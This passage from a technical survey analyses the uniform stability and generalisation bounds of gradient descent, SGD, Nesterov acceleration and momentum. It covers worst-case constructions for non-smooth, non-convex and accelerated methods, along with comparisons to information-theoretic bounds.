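The squared distance after a step on a shared example has the same three terms as for a smooth loss. With a smooth loss, the middle term, −2η⟨g_u − g_v, u − v⟩, was large enough to cancel the last one, η²‖g_u − g_v‖². Without smoothness, monotonicity guarantees only that the middle term does not increase the distance, and the last term can be as large as 4L²η². The squared distance therefore grows by at most 4L²η² per step, so k shared steps from nearly the same point separate the runs by at most about 2Lη√k. The bound grows like √k rather than k because,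 by monotonicity, a step cannot push the runs directly apart along the line between them unless they first cross over. The worst push that can recur at every step is at right angles to that line.

The differing example adds a further term. Let aₜ be the most by which the two runs' gradients at step t could differ if both were taken at the same point. For SGD, aₜ is 2L when the algorithm draws the differing example and 0 otherwise. For full-batch gradient descent it is 2L/n at every step. The recurrence is then

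δₜ₊₁² ≤ δₜ² + 4L²η² + 2ηaₜδₜ.

To solve it, write A for the sum of all the aₜ, and suppose that δ_T is the largest distance so far (otherwise, apply the argument to the step at which the largest distance occurred). Then δ_T² ≤ 4L²η²T + 2ηA δ_T, and completing the square gives

δ_T ≤ 2Lη√T + 2ηA.

A equals 2LT/n for full-batch gradient descent, and its expected value is the same for with-replacement SGD. The expected distance is therefore at most 2Lη√T + 4LηT/n for both algorithms. The second term is twice the bound for smooth losses, and the first arises because non-smooth losses can have kinks.

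During the first pass, SGD does better than this. The two runs are identical until SGD draws the differing example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. The expected value of the first term therefore shrinks by that factor when T < n. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so its first term does not shrink.

The table gives bounds on argument stability for L = 1 and parameters in a ball of radius one. The lower bounds omit constant factors. Every upper bound is also capped at 2, since no two points in the ball are more than 2 apart.

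| Algorithm | Smooth loss, upper bound | Non-smooth loss, upper bound | Non-smooth loss, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 2ηT/n | 4η√T + 4ηT/n | η√T + ηT/n |
| With-replacement SGD | 2ηT/n | min(1, T/n)·4η√T + 4ηT/n | min(1, T/n)·η√T + ηT/n |
| SGD with one random order, reused in every pass | 2ηT/n | min(1, T/n)·2η√T + 4ηT/n | min(1, T/n)·η√T + ηT/n |

The factor min(1, T/n) comes from averaging over the algorithm's random choices. In runs where SGD draws the differing example early, the distance can reach the full η√T even when T is much smaller than n.

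### A loss that pushes sideways at every step

The lower bounds come from a problem with only two kinds of example. Let D be the smaller of T and 1/η², and let

- f(w; 0) = max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν},
- f(w; 1) = −(w₁ + … + w_D)/K,

where ν is a tiny positive number and K is very large. The dataset S′ contains only examples of type 0. S is the same except for a single example of type 1. Training starts at w = 0.

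On S′, SGD never moves, because every coordinate is below ν and so the maximum and the gradient are both 0. On S, it also stays still until it draws the type 1 example. That step raises the first D coordinates by η/K, which is tiny but larger than ν, so all D coordinates now lie just above the kink.

At the next example of type 0, all the entries wᵢ − ν tie for the maximum. The subgradient is the unit vector along the first coordinate, so SGD lowers w₁ by η, which is much more than the drift. The largest entry is now w₂ − ν, so the next step lowers w₂ by η, and so on. Apart from the drift, each step is at right angles to the current position, so by Pythagoras the run is η√k from the origin after k such steps. The run on S′ is still at the origin, so the two runs are also η√k apart. The proof of the upper bound gives 2η√k because it assumes that the two gradients point in opposite directions,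 while here one of them is zero.

Full-batch gradient descent uses the type 1 example in its first step, so the sideways moves begin at once. SGD starts these moves only after it draws that example, which probably never happens if T < n. Averaging over the waiting time gives a distance of order ηT^1.5/n, as in the table. Returning the average of the parameters does not help, because the coordinates that SGD lowered in the first half of training stay low throughout the second half.

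Bassily and colleagues let the adversary choose which subgradient the algorithm receives at a tie, but this choice is not essential. Giving each coordinate its own slightly different ν removes the ties, so the maximum has a unique gradient at every point the run visits.

The construction makes the parameters differ between the two runs, but not the loss on either kind of example. At the end of training, f(w; 0) is practically zero in both runs, and so is f(w; 1) because K is so large. The instability affects the loss only at a test point that neither dataset contains, such as one with the loss −(w₁ + … + w_D)/√D, which is 1-Lipschitz and differs between the runs by about η√D once SGD has lowered all D coordinates. Uniform stability covers every possible test point, including this one, so the bound on it is also tight. The instability would not show up on a test example drawn from the same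 source as the training data, so other constructions are needed to determine whether it can do harm on new data. The answer differs between one-pass SGD and full-batch gradient descent.

The construction needs at least min(T, 1/η²) dimensions, because each sideways step uses a new coordinate. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) lists the same rates with the same condition on the dimension. In one dimension, SGD with a constant step size avoids the problem because the runs cannot move sideways. Two runs that step on the same example cannot move further apart unless they cross, and after crossing they are at most 2Lη apart. One draw of the differing example can already put them 2Lη apart, so the steps on shared examples add nothing to the smooth bound.

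The lower bound also requires training to begin exactly where the D kinks meet. Bassily and colleagues concede that a random starting point would keep the runs away from this region, and that rotating the loss at random to compensate makes the lower bound too weak to be useful. They left finding a lower bound that survives randomisation as an open problem. The theorem is therefore tight as a bound over all starting points, but the η√T term may well be pessimistic for a run with random initialisation.

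### Small steps, and many of them

For non-smooth losses, the stability bound depends on the step size η and the number of steps T separately, not only on their product. The next table uses n = 10,000, L = 1 and a ball of radius one, and fixes ηT at √n = 100, which makes ηT/n equal to the optimisation error 1/(ηT).

| Passes | Steps T | Step size η | η√T | ηT/n | 1/(ηT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
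| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first row uses the textbook step size for one-pass SGD, η = 1/√n. For a smooth loss, the stability would be about 0.01. With the non-smooth loss, the kink term is 1, and the constant in front of it makes the bound at least 2. The bound is vacuous because the loss only ranges from −1 to 1. A smaller step size helps a little. With η = 0.001 and a single pass, η√T and 1/(ηT) are both 0.1, which is n^(−1/4) instead of the optimal n^(−1/2).

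In the last row, with η = n^(−3/2) and T = n², all three terms are 0.01. Their sum is of order 1/√n, the best possible rate for this class of problems, so the stability argument still gives the optimal excess risk for multi-pass SGD on non-smooth losses. However, it requires n² steps, or a hundred million gradient computations, while the classical analysis of one-pass SGD needs ten thousand. The proof also works if SGD visits the examples in the same deterministic order in every pass. Full-batch gradient descent needs more computation, since each of the n² steps computes n gradients.

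Decaying step sizes do not reduce the number of steps T that the stability bound requires. For a small optimisation error, the sum of the step sizes must be at least of order √n. For stability, the square root of the sum of their squares must be at most of order 1/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most √T times that square root, so √T must be at least of order n, and T at least of order n². This limits what the stability bound can prove, but SGD itself can succeed with fewer steps. One-pass SGD reaches the optimal rate with the settings in the first row, where the bound is vacuous.

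In the same year, Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also arrived at n² steps for the hinge loss. They average the distance between the runs over the data instead of taking the worst case, and they do not need a bounded domain. The extra term remains in their bound after averaging. Their analysis also covers losses whose gradient changes by at most a constant times ‖u − v‖^α, where α ranges from 0 for a loss with kinks to 1 for a smooth loss. Raising the hinge loss to a power q between 1 and 2 gives α = q − 1.

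For α of at least 1/2, about n steps suffice for the optimal rate, as for a smooth loss. For smaller α, the theorem uses n^((2 − α)/(1 + α)) steps. With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, that is 10,000 passes over the data for the hinge loss (α = 0). Raising the hinge loss to the power 1.25 (α = 1/4) rounds the kink slightly and reduces this to about 400,000 steps, or 40 passes.

### A use in private learning

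Running SGD for n² iterations with tiny steps is impractical for ordinary training, but it suits differentially private learning. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε, apart from a very small probability p. Like uniform stability, this definition considers the worst case over twin datasets, but it constrains the whole distribution of the output, not just an expected loss.

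The standard method is noisy SGD, which adds Gaussian noise to every gradient. Bassily and colleagues ran it for n² steps with a constant step size. The stability analysis goes through unchanged, because one can give both runs the same noise, which then cancels in the distance between them. With L = 1 and a ball of radius one, the expected excess risk is of order

1/√n + √(d log(1/p))/(εn),

which is the optimal rate for private learning with convex Lipschitz losses. The second term is the price of privacy. For n = 10,000, ε = 1 and p = 10⁻⁶, and again ignoring constants, it is about 0.012 with 1,000 parameters, close to the statistical error of 0.01. With 100,000 parameters it is about 0.12 and dominates.

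An earlier algorithm by Feldman, Koren and Talwar reached the same rate for non-smooth losses. However, it solved a series of regularised problems in phases, with changing step sizes and noise levels, and needed √log(1/p) times as many gradient computations. The gain from the new analysis was mostly simplicity. Neither algorithm is practical for large datasets, since a million records would require about 10¹² gradient computations.

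### Where information-theoretic bounds fall short

Information-theoretic bounds are an alternative to stability bounds. They limit the gap by how much the trained model reveals about its training sample. If I is the mutual information between the two, the gap is at most L·R·√(2I/n) for parameters in a ball of radius R. A refined version pairs each training example with an unused one and measures how well someone who sees the model and all 2n examples can tell which example in each pair was used for training. This conditional information, J, is at most n log 2, and the gap is at most L·R·√(8J/n). Either bound gives the optimal rate only if its information term stays constant as n grows.

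Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) showed in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* that conditional mutual information can grow in proportion to n for gradient descent, even where stability proves the optimal rate. Their simplest example has the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩ on the unit ball, where z is a unit vector along one of 2n² coordinates, chosen at random. Gradient descent with T = n² and η = n^(−3/2) returns a multiple of the sample average, whose non-zero coordinates identify the training examples. By the birthday paradox, all 2n examples are distinct with probability about 37%, and the model then reveals which n of them were used for training.

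The conditional information is therefore at least about n/4, so the bound based on it is at least 1.4 at every sample size. For n = 10,000, the actual gap is about 0.01 and the stability bound 2ηT/n is 0.02. The loss is linear, so non-smoothness does not cause the information-based bound to fail, and the bound of Hardt and colleagues is already tighter.

A common remedy is to analyse a noisy copy of the model, which reveals less about the training data, and to add the change in loss that the noise causes. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a loss with kinks for which this remedy fails. Its examples are strings of random bits, and the dimension is so large that between T/2 and T coordinates typically have bit 0 in every training example. A maximum term like that of Bassily and colleagues pushes each of these coordinates to −η, while a quadratic penalty holds the others near zero, so the model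 again reveals its training data. Noise strong enough to hide steps of size η would have to act on exponentially many coordinates, which would change the loss by a constant amount. The resulting bound stays above a constant at every noise level, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution, while the true gap is at most of order 1/√n. The related PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the distribution of trained models with a reference distribution, fail on the same example.

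These theorems rule out particular bounds, some of which later work has repaired. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces the range of the loss in the information bounds with a stability parameter. On the linear example, the new bound shrinks like 1/√n, but only because the stability bound already does.

They also discuss a case in which the information bound is tighter than the stability bound, so neither method is better on every problem. Each example is v or −v with equal probability, for a unit vector v, and the loss is −L⟨w, z⟩ on a ball of radius R. An exact minimiser of the empirical risk depends only on which sign is in the majority. Changing one example can flip the majority when the signs are nearly tied, so the uniform stability is 2LR however large n is. But near-ties are rare, and the model contains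 at most one bit of information about the sample, so the information bound has the correct order LR/√n.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, repaired the information bounds without using stability. They project the model onto a few random directions, round it, and measure the information in the compressed version, then add the change in the generalisation gap that compression causes. Their bound is of order 1/√n on later counterexamples of the same kind, where the original bounds do not shrink with n. They also report that a compressed bound shrinks on the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues. These proofs cover particular constructed problems, whereas the stability bound with η = n^(−3/2) and T = n² covers every convex Lipschitz loss on a bounded set.

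## Smooth non-convex losses: decaying steps, constant steps and exponential growth

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the convex bounds do not cover them. Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound for losses that are L-Lipschitz and β-smooth but not convex. The difficulty is that a step on a shared example can now push the two runs apart. On the hill −βw²/2, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 + ηβ, so two runs on either side of the top move away from each other. No β-smooth loss can do worse, because one step adds at most ηβ times the distance between the runs. The growth recursion becomes

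E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηₜβ) E δₜ + 2ηₜL/n.

With a constant step size, the distance can grow exponentially. If ηβ = 0.01, it can double every 70 steps, and one pass over 10,000 examples can multiply it by 10⁴³. Hardt and colleagues therefore shrink the steps, with ηₜ at most c/t for a constant c. From step t₀ to step T, shared examples then multiply the distance by at most (T/t₀)^a, where a = βc, so the growth is at most polynomial in T.

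### The burn-in argument

Even this slower growth is too fast if it starts at the first step, when the steps are largest. But the two runs stay identical until SGD draws the differing example, which probably takes a long time. As in the non-smooth case, the probability that SGD draws it within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and this also holds for shuffled passes.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. If SGD draws the example within t₀ steps, the losses of the two runs on a test point differ by at most 1, however far apart the parameters are. If it does not, the distance at step t₀ is still zero, and the step size has fallen to c/t₀. Hardt and colleagues combine the two cases into

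uniform stability ≤ t₀/n + L · E[δ_T | δ_{t₀} = 0].

To bound the last term, note that each later step t adds at most 2cL/(tn) to the expected distance, and the steps after it multiply this by at most (T/t)^a. Summing over all t after t₀ gives about (2L/(βn)) · (T/t₀)^a. A later t₀ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. SGD itself does not use t₀, so the proof can choose the best value, which is t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(1+a)) · T^(a/(1+a)). The result is

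uniform stability ≤ (1 + 1/a)/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+a)) · T^(a/(1+a)).

For example, let L = β = 1/2 and c = 2, so that a = 1, with n = 10,000 and T = 100,000. The best t₀ is 316. SGD draws the differing example in the first 316 steps with probability at most 3.2%, and growth after step 316 adds 0.032, so the bound is 0.063. With t₀ = 1, the growth term alone would be 10, which would make the bound vacuous.

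Ignoring constants, the bound is T^(a/(1+a))/n, which stays below 1 until T reaches about n^(1+1/a), or n² steps for a = 1. The bound hardly depends on T when a is small, and it approaches T/n as a grows, which is no better than bounding the probability that SGD ever draws the differing example.

The shrinking steps that make this work also slow training. With c = 2, the first 100,000 step sizes add up to only about 24, while a constant step size of 0.01 would add up to 1,000. Lei (2023) points out in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* that, with steps of c/t, the known bound on the gradient of the empirical risk decreases only as 1/log T. The theorem therefore covers runs that may still be far from a minimum.

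### A sharper rate and the gap in its proof

Zhang and colleagues tested this bound with the same kind of quadratic loss as in the convex case, but with curvature −β along the direction v in which the twin datasets differ. For steps of about a/(βt), with a below 0.1 and T above n, they proved that the stability is at least T^a/(6n^(1+a)). Their proof counts only the growth after step n, by which time SGD has drawn the differing example with a probability of about 63%.

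This rate was lower than the upper bound, so they tried to tighten the upper bound. They averaged over the step at which SGD first draws the example, instead of choosing one cutoff t₀, and got an upper bound of order T^a/n^(1+a), the same order as their lower bound. For SGD with replacement, the upper bound in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 preprint has an extra factor of log n, which the published version removes. The table compares the two rates without constants for n = 10,000 and T = 100,000.

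| | a = 0.1 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues: T^(a/(1+a))/n | 0.00028 | 0.032 |
| Zhang and colleagues: T^a/n^(1+a) | 0.00013 | 0.001 |
| The second is smaller as long as | T < n¹¹ = 10⁴⁴ | T < n² = 10⁸ |

The second rate is smaller whenever T^(a/(1+a)) is below n, which holds for any realistic training run when a is small. However, the new bound can still be larger once constants are included. With a = 0.1 and L = β = 1, the original theorem gives 0.0007 and the new one, whose constant is 16, gives 0.002.

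The new upper bound also has a more serious problem. When SGD first draws the differing example at step t, the update can push the two runs apart by up to 2aL/(βt). The proof should count this push in full because the draw has already happened. But the preprint uses a bound for runs that have not yet drawn the example, which weights each push by its probability, 1/n. If the draw happens at the first step, with a = 0.1, β = 1 and n = 10,000, the runs can move 0.2L apart, but the proof allows only 0.0002L.

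The quadratic loss itself shows the effect. Solving the recursion for these quadratics from the convex case, now with curvature −β, gives the exact expected distance:

E δ_T = [(1 + η₁β)(1 + η₂β)⋯(1 + η_Tβ) − 1] / (βn).

With steps of a/(βt), the distance is about (T^a − 1)/(βn), so it shrinks with the sample size like 1/n rather than 1/n^(1+a). This example alone does not determine whether the upper bound is tight, because the quadratic is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, while the upper bound assumes a Lipschitz loss.

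### A bounded loss that reaches the original rate

A loss made of cosines meets all the conditions. Let the model be a single number w, and let there be two types of example, with losses

f(w; 0) = (1 + cos w)/2 and f(w; 1) = (1 − sin w)/2.

Both losses lie between 0 and 1, and L = β = 1/2. The dataset S′ contains only examples of type 0, and S is the same except for one example of type 1. Training starts at w = 0, the top of the hill for type 0.

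On S′, the gradient is always zero, so SGD never moves and its loss on type 0 stays at 1. On S, SGD stays at the top until it draws the type 1 example at some step τ, which moves w right by ητ/2. Steps on type 0 then move w downhill, each multiplying tan(w/2) by at least 1 + ηₜ/2 until w reaches π/2. Past π/2, the loss on type 0 is below 1/2, and later draws of the type 1 example pull w back towards π/2 but never beyond it.

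With steps of 2/t (a = 1), w is about 1/τ after the first draw, and the remaining steps multiply tan(w/2) by about T/τ. So w passes π/2 by step T if τ² is at most about T/2. For T = 100,000, the first draw must come within the first 223 steps, which has probability 2.2% for n = 10,000. The two runs' losses on type 0 then differ by at least 1/2, so the uniform stability is at least 0.011.

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues gives 0.063 for this problem, about six times the true value. The sharper bound gives 16L²T/n² = 0.004, which is below the true value, so it cannot hold as stated. For other values of a, the same calculation gives a stability of order T^(a/(1+a))/n, so the rate of Hardt and colleagues is correct for bounded losses up to a factor that depends on a. When a is as small as 0.1, that factor is large and the cosine example violates the sharper bound only at extremely large n,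 so the dispute matters little in practice. The preprint's bounds for on-average stability use the same faulty proof step.

The original theorem is still the usual reference. For example, *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as the non-convex result in its review of stability bounds.

### Constant steps

Practitioners often keep the step size constant for long stretches of training. For this case, Zhang and colleagues use the same quadratic, with twin examples along the direction v of negative curvature. They prove that after T > n steps the stability is at least

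exp(aT/2)/n²,

where a is proportional to the step size. The idea is that SGD draws the differing example at the very first step with probability 1/n, and every later step then multiplies the distance. They conclude that, for smooth non-convex losses without further assumptions, any better analysis is hopeless.

For the quadratic, the expected distance after T steps of constant size η is exactly [(1 + ηβ)^T − 1]/(βn). If ηβ = 0.01, β = 1 and n = 10,000, it reaches 1 after 926 steps, less than a tenth of a pass through the data.

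But the loss in this example has no lower bound, and its slope grows without limit as w moves along v. With a = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the theorem gives a stability of about 10²⁰⁹ after one pass. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a stability above 1, and two runs on an L-Lipschitz loss cannot be more than 2LηT apart. The result therefore shows that the recursion can grow exponentially, but not that SGD behaves this way on the losses Hardt and colleagues considered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same difference for their lower bound with decaying steps, which exceeds the upper bound for bounded losses when T is very large.

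Lei extends the burn-in to the whole run. If the expected loss is at most B, the uniform stability is therefore at most 2BT/n for any step size, whether or not the loss is smooth. This bound rules out exponential growth but is useful only when T is much smaller than n.

In the worst case, one cannot do much better. When SGD runs on the cosine loss with η = 0.1, the first draw of the type 1 example moves w to 0.05, and about 76 more steps take it past π/2. The small distance between the runs grows exponentially, so they separate almost completely soon after the draw. The bounded loss limits how much their losses can differ, so the stability is close to the probability that the example has been drawn. For n = 10,000, the stability is about 0.09 after 1,000 steps, where T/n is 0.1, and about 0.63 after one pass.

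In 2023 Lei called a better stability analysis for T > n an open question. The cosine example implies that any such analysis needs either an extra assumption or a weaker notion than uniform stability, since a constant step size already gives a uniform stability parameter of order 1 when T > n.

Lei also uses the T/n bound to derive a guarantee for training. SGD on a non-convex loss may stop at a poor local minimum, so Lei measures success by the gradient of the population risk instead of the excess risk. With about n^(2/3) steps of size about n^(−1/3), the expected length of this gradient is at most of order n^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, n = 10,000 gives about 460 steps and a bound of about 0.2. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. Lei notes that the standard analysis of one-pass SGD gives better rates.

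### Separate basins: constant stability and a vanishing gap

The cosine example shows that uniform stability can be large but leaves open whether the generalisation gap is large too. Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, give an example in which the stability stays constant as n grows while the gap goes to zero.

The model is a number w between 0 and 4, and training starts at a uniformly random point. Examples are of type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, and the losses are

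- f(w; 0) = min{(w − 1)², 1/2 + (w − 3)²/2},
- f(w; 1) = (w − 1)².

The loss for type 0 has two basins, one around w = 1 and one around w = 3, which meet in a kink at w = 2. The loss for type 1 has a single basin around w = 1. The step size is 1/3.

If the dataset contains only type 0 examples, a run that starts below 2 converges to 1 and a run that starts above 2 converges to 3, so each happens half the time. If one example is replaced with a type 1 example, then whenever SGD draws it, the step takes w to w/3 + 2/3, which is at most 2 wherever the run was. From then on, both types pull w towards 1. Given enough steps, SGD draws the new example and every run ends at 1.

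On a type 1 test example, the loss at w = 1 is 0 and the loss at w = 3 is 4. Runs on the first dataset therefore have an average loss of 2, and runs on the second have a loss of 0. The uniform stability is at least 2 for every sample size, because one example decides which basin a run ends in.

The generalisation gap is usually zero, because a random sample almost always contains many examples of type 1, and SGD then ends at w = 1, where both types have zero loss. A sample contains no type 1 examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, and in that case half the runs end at w = 3, where the empirical risk is 0.5 and the population risk is 2.25. The expected gap after many steps is therefore 0.875/2ⁿ. At n = 20 this is below one in a million, while the uniform stability is still at least 2.

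Here a sharper analysis of SGD's uniform stability would not give a tight bound, because the stability itself is large. The worst pair of twin datasets involves a sample that almost never occurs. On-average stability is as small as the generalisation gap. The kink makes the loss non-smooth, but rounding it off would affect only the few runs that start next to it. Uniform stability and the gap can also differ for convex losses, as Shin and Park found for gradient descent with rounded parameters.

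### Conditions that prevent the growth

Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay with penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² reduces the growth factor for a shared example from 1 + ηβ to at most 1 + η(β − μ). For decaying steps, this lowers a and therefore the exponent of T. For constant steps, the exponential growth disappears only when μ reaches β. A penalty that strong makes any β-smooth loss convex, so the earlier theorems already cover this case. Dropout, which sets random parts of each gradient to zero, reduces the effective value of L but does not change the exponent of T.

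Park and colleagues use a condition that allows separate basins. They divide the parameter space into P pieces and require the loss to be strongly convex and smooth on each. With a suitable constant step size, the steps within a piece bring different runs closer together, so the starting point has less and less effect. After many steps, SGD's position depends almost entirely on roughly the last log n examples and on the pieces it visited. Up to a small error, SGD can therefore reach only a limited number of positions. Each depends on only a few of the n examples, so its empirical risk is close to its population risk, and a union bound extends this to all the positions.

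The resulting bound on the gap is of order √(log n · log(nP)/n) with high probability, and it does not grow with the number of steps. In the example with two basins, P is 2, so the theorem correctly implies that the gap vanishes as n grows, although the bound shrinks much more slowly than 1/2ⁿ. If the loss only approximately satisfies the condition, with gradients off by at most ξ, the bound gains a term proportional to ξ.

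The bound depends on the number of pieces, P, only through log P, so even a million pieces add little. The condition fits some models well, such as Park and colleagues' example of training a single layer of a ReLU network, whose units output max{0, input}, with weight decay. But P can be enormous. If it doubles with each additional unit, log P grows in proportion to the number of units, and the bound becomes vacuous for networks with more units than training examples. For general smooth losses, Park and colleagues approximate the loss by strongly convex pieces, which adds a factor of √d to the bound, where d is the number of parameters. The bound then gives no useful guarantee for networks with more parameters than examples.

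*Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) gives a two-term bound for a variant of SGD with added perturbations. The first term depends on the training trajectory and shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√(nb) in the earlier bound for bounded losses, where b is the batch size. The second term measures how flat the loss is and remains stable as training continues, whereas the corresponding terms in earlier bounds grew with the number of steps. The bound avoids exponential growth without requiring convexity or shrinking steps of size c/t, but it is small only if the flatness term is small, which depends on the model and the data.

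## Momentum, acceleration and rounding: what changing the optimiser does to stability

Most practitioners add momentum to SGD, carrying part of each step over into the next. Each example then keeps moving the parameters in later steps, and Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum speeds up training but worsens generalisation. A general inequality gives some support to this suspicion by setting a minimum loss of stability for a given training speed, but some methods lose far more stability than others.

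### A floor under stability plus optimisation error

Uniform stability plus optimisation error is at least as large as the expected excess risk. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, combined this with a limit from statistics. For convex, β-smooth losses on a set of size D, no learning method can guarantee an excess risk below order βD²/√n. The reason is that some pairs of distributions have different best models, yet nobody can reliably tell them apart from n examples. So for every algorithm, every T and every n,

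worst-case stability + worst-case optimisation error ≥ βD²/(C√n),

where C is a universal constant.

For full-batch gradient descent, if every loss has its minimum inside the set, each gradient has norm at most βD, so the stability is at most 2ηβ²D²T/n. The known guarantee on the optimisation error does not depend on n, so we can choose n to make the inequality most informative. At √n = 4CηβT, the stability term is at most half the floor, so the optimisation error must be at least the other half, which is D²/(8C²ηT). Gradient descent therefore cannot converge faster than order D²/(ηT) in the worst case, which matches the textbook upper bound.

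The same argument limits how stable fast methods can be. If a method's optimisation error shrinks like βD²/T², the best possible rate for smooth convex losses, then its stability parameter must be at least of order βD²T²/n when n is of order T⁴. The corresponding order for gradient descent is βD²T/n.

The proof uses stability only to bound the generalisation gap, so the inequality also holds with the worst-case gap in place of the stability. Once the optimisation error is well below 1/√n, however, the inequality requires only a stability of order 1/√n, not one that keeps growing with T. It is also loose for SGD with a constant step size, since it permits an error of 1/T, while SGD's error stops falling at a level set by its gradient noise.

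### Nesterov's method and a conjecture that failed

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method reaches the 1/T² rate. It takes the gradient at a look-ahead point v:

wₜ = vₜ₋₁ − η∇f(vₜ₋₁), vₜ = wₜ + μₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁), with μₜ = (t − 1)/(t + 2).

In Nesterov's method, the momentum parameter μₜ rises towards 1, so an early gradient keeps moving the parameters for the rest of the run. For quadratic losses, Chen and colleagues proved that the full-batch version has uniform stability at most 4ηL²T²/n, and that a linear loss reaches this rate. They conjectured the same bound for all smooth convex losses, which would have placed Nesterov's method at the lower bound.

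Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, disproved the conjecture. In one dimension, let δₜ be the signed difference between two runs on the same loss. Then

δₜ₊₁ = aₜ[(1 + μₜ)δₜ − μₜδₜ₋₁],

where aₜ is 1 minus η times the curvature between the two look-ahead points. On a quadratic, aₜ never changes and the difference grows at most in proportion to t. Other convex losses can be flat in one place and curved in another. Take μ = 0.9 and η = 1/β, and suppose that the runs meet curvature β at every third step and none in between. If δ is d at one step and 0 at the next, it continues as −0.9d, −1.71d, 0, 1.54d, 2.92d, 0. The curved step brings the runs together, but the run that was behind arrives faster and overtakes. Every three steps multiply the difference by −1.71, which makes a factor of about 214 in thirty steps.

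The remaining task was to find a single convex function that produces such a pattern. Attia and Koren start with the straight line −Lw and run the method from two points a distance ε apart. About every 10/(ηβ) steps, they bend the function with curvature β only between the runs' current positions. The slope is then gentler for the run in front than for the run behind, which overtakes it on the next straight stretch, and the distance between them at least triples by the next bend. This continues until the distance is about L/(3β). A final curve and a plateau give the function a minimum.

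This result extends to training data through a pair of datasets that differ in one example. Almost all the examples have the constructed loss. The differing example has zero loss in one dataset, and in the other its loss has a small slope that vanishes after the first step. The two runs are therefore about βη²L/n apart after one step, and from then on they behave like runs from different starting points. The uniform stability grows exponentially in T, from order 1/n to L²/(3β) after a number of steps proportional to log n.

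With L = β = η = 1 and a hundred million examples, the stability is at least 1/3 after 250 steps, whereas the conjecture would have given 0.0025 and the bound for gradient descent is 0.000005. The constructed loss depends on n and η but not on T. Attia and Koren expect no such problem for strongly convex losses, where the method quickly approaches a unique minimum from any starting point.

### Acceleration without the exponential growth

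The example left open whether any accelerated method could be stable. A year later, *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization* (Attia and Koren, 2022) showed how to make one. The procedure adds the penalty (α/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the empirical risk, runs any optimiser until it is very close to the penalised minimum, halves α, and repeats.

The penalised minimiser has a stability of order L²/(αn), as in any strongly convex problem, and the penalty adds an error of order αD². If the optimiser's error falls like 1/T^γ, T steps allow α to be as small as about β/T^γ, up to logarithmic factors. The error is then of order βD²/T^γ and the stability of order L²T^γ/(βn). With Nesterov's method, γ is 2, so the new method has nearly the 1/T² rate and the T²/n stability of the original conjecture. Acceleration therefore does not require the exponential growth, which comes from Nesterov's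 particular recursion. *Black-Box Uniform Stability for Non-Euclidean Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) extends the conversion to other ways of measuring distance.

### Momentum in SGD

SGD with Polyak's heavy-ball momentum uses a constant μ below 1:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + μ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − η∇f(wₜ; z).

With momentum μ, a gradient first moves the parameters by η times its length, then by μ times the previous amount at each later step, for a total approaching η/(1 − μ) times its length. Ramezani-Kebrya, Khisti and Liang (2021), in *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum*, used a one-dimensional loss with slope L or −L to show that uniform stability can grow without limit as the number of passes increases. On this loss the stability is about 2ηL²T/((1 − μ)n) for long runs. With μ = 0.9, that is ten times the value for plain SGD with the same η, and equal to the value for plain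 SGD with step size 10η.

The example therefore shows that momentum enlarges the effective step size, and the instability of plain SGD with a constant step size also grows without limit on it. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues also state a lower bound of order T/n for steps that shrink over time. That bound cannot hold on their example when μ is a constant below 1, because the total movement is at most L/(1 − μ) times the sum of the step sizes. As a remedy, they propose early momentum, which switches momentum off after a set number of steps.

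Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved the first upper bounds for general smooth convex losses with any constant μ below 1. They measure the squared distance between two runs, averaged over random samples and over the position of the replaced example. The losses must be non-negative but need not be Lipschitz. For heavy-ball momentum with η ≤ (1 − μ)²/(β(1 + μ)(3 − μ)), the average squared distance after T steps is at most

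[2(1 + μ)²/(1 − μ)³ + T/((1 − μ)²n)] · (8eβη²/n) · Σ E R_S(wₖ),

where e is Euler's number and the sum adds up the training loss along the run. At μ = 0 this is the known average-case bound for plain SGD. With μ = 0.9 and the same η, the bound on the distance is 49 times larger than for plain SGD after one pass, and 13 times larger after a hundred. The ratio tends to 10, which is the factor 1/(1 − μ) from the linear example. Nesterov's form of momentum with constant μ has a similar bound.

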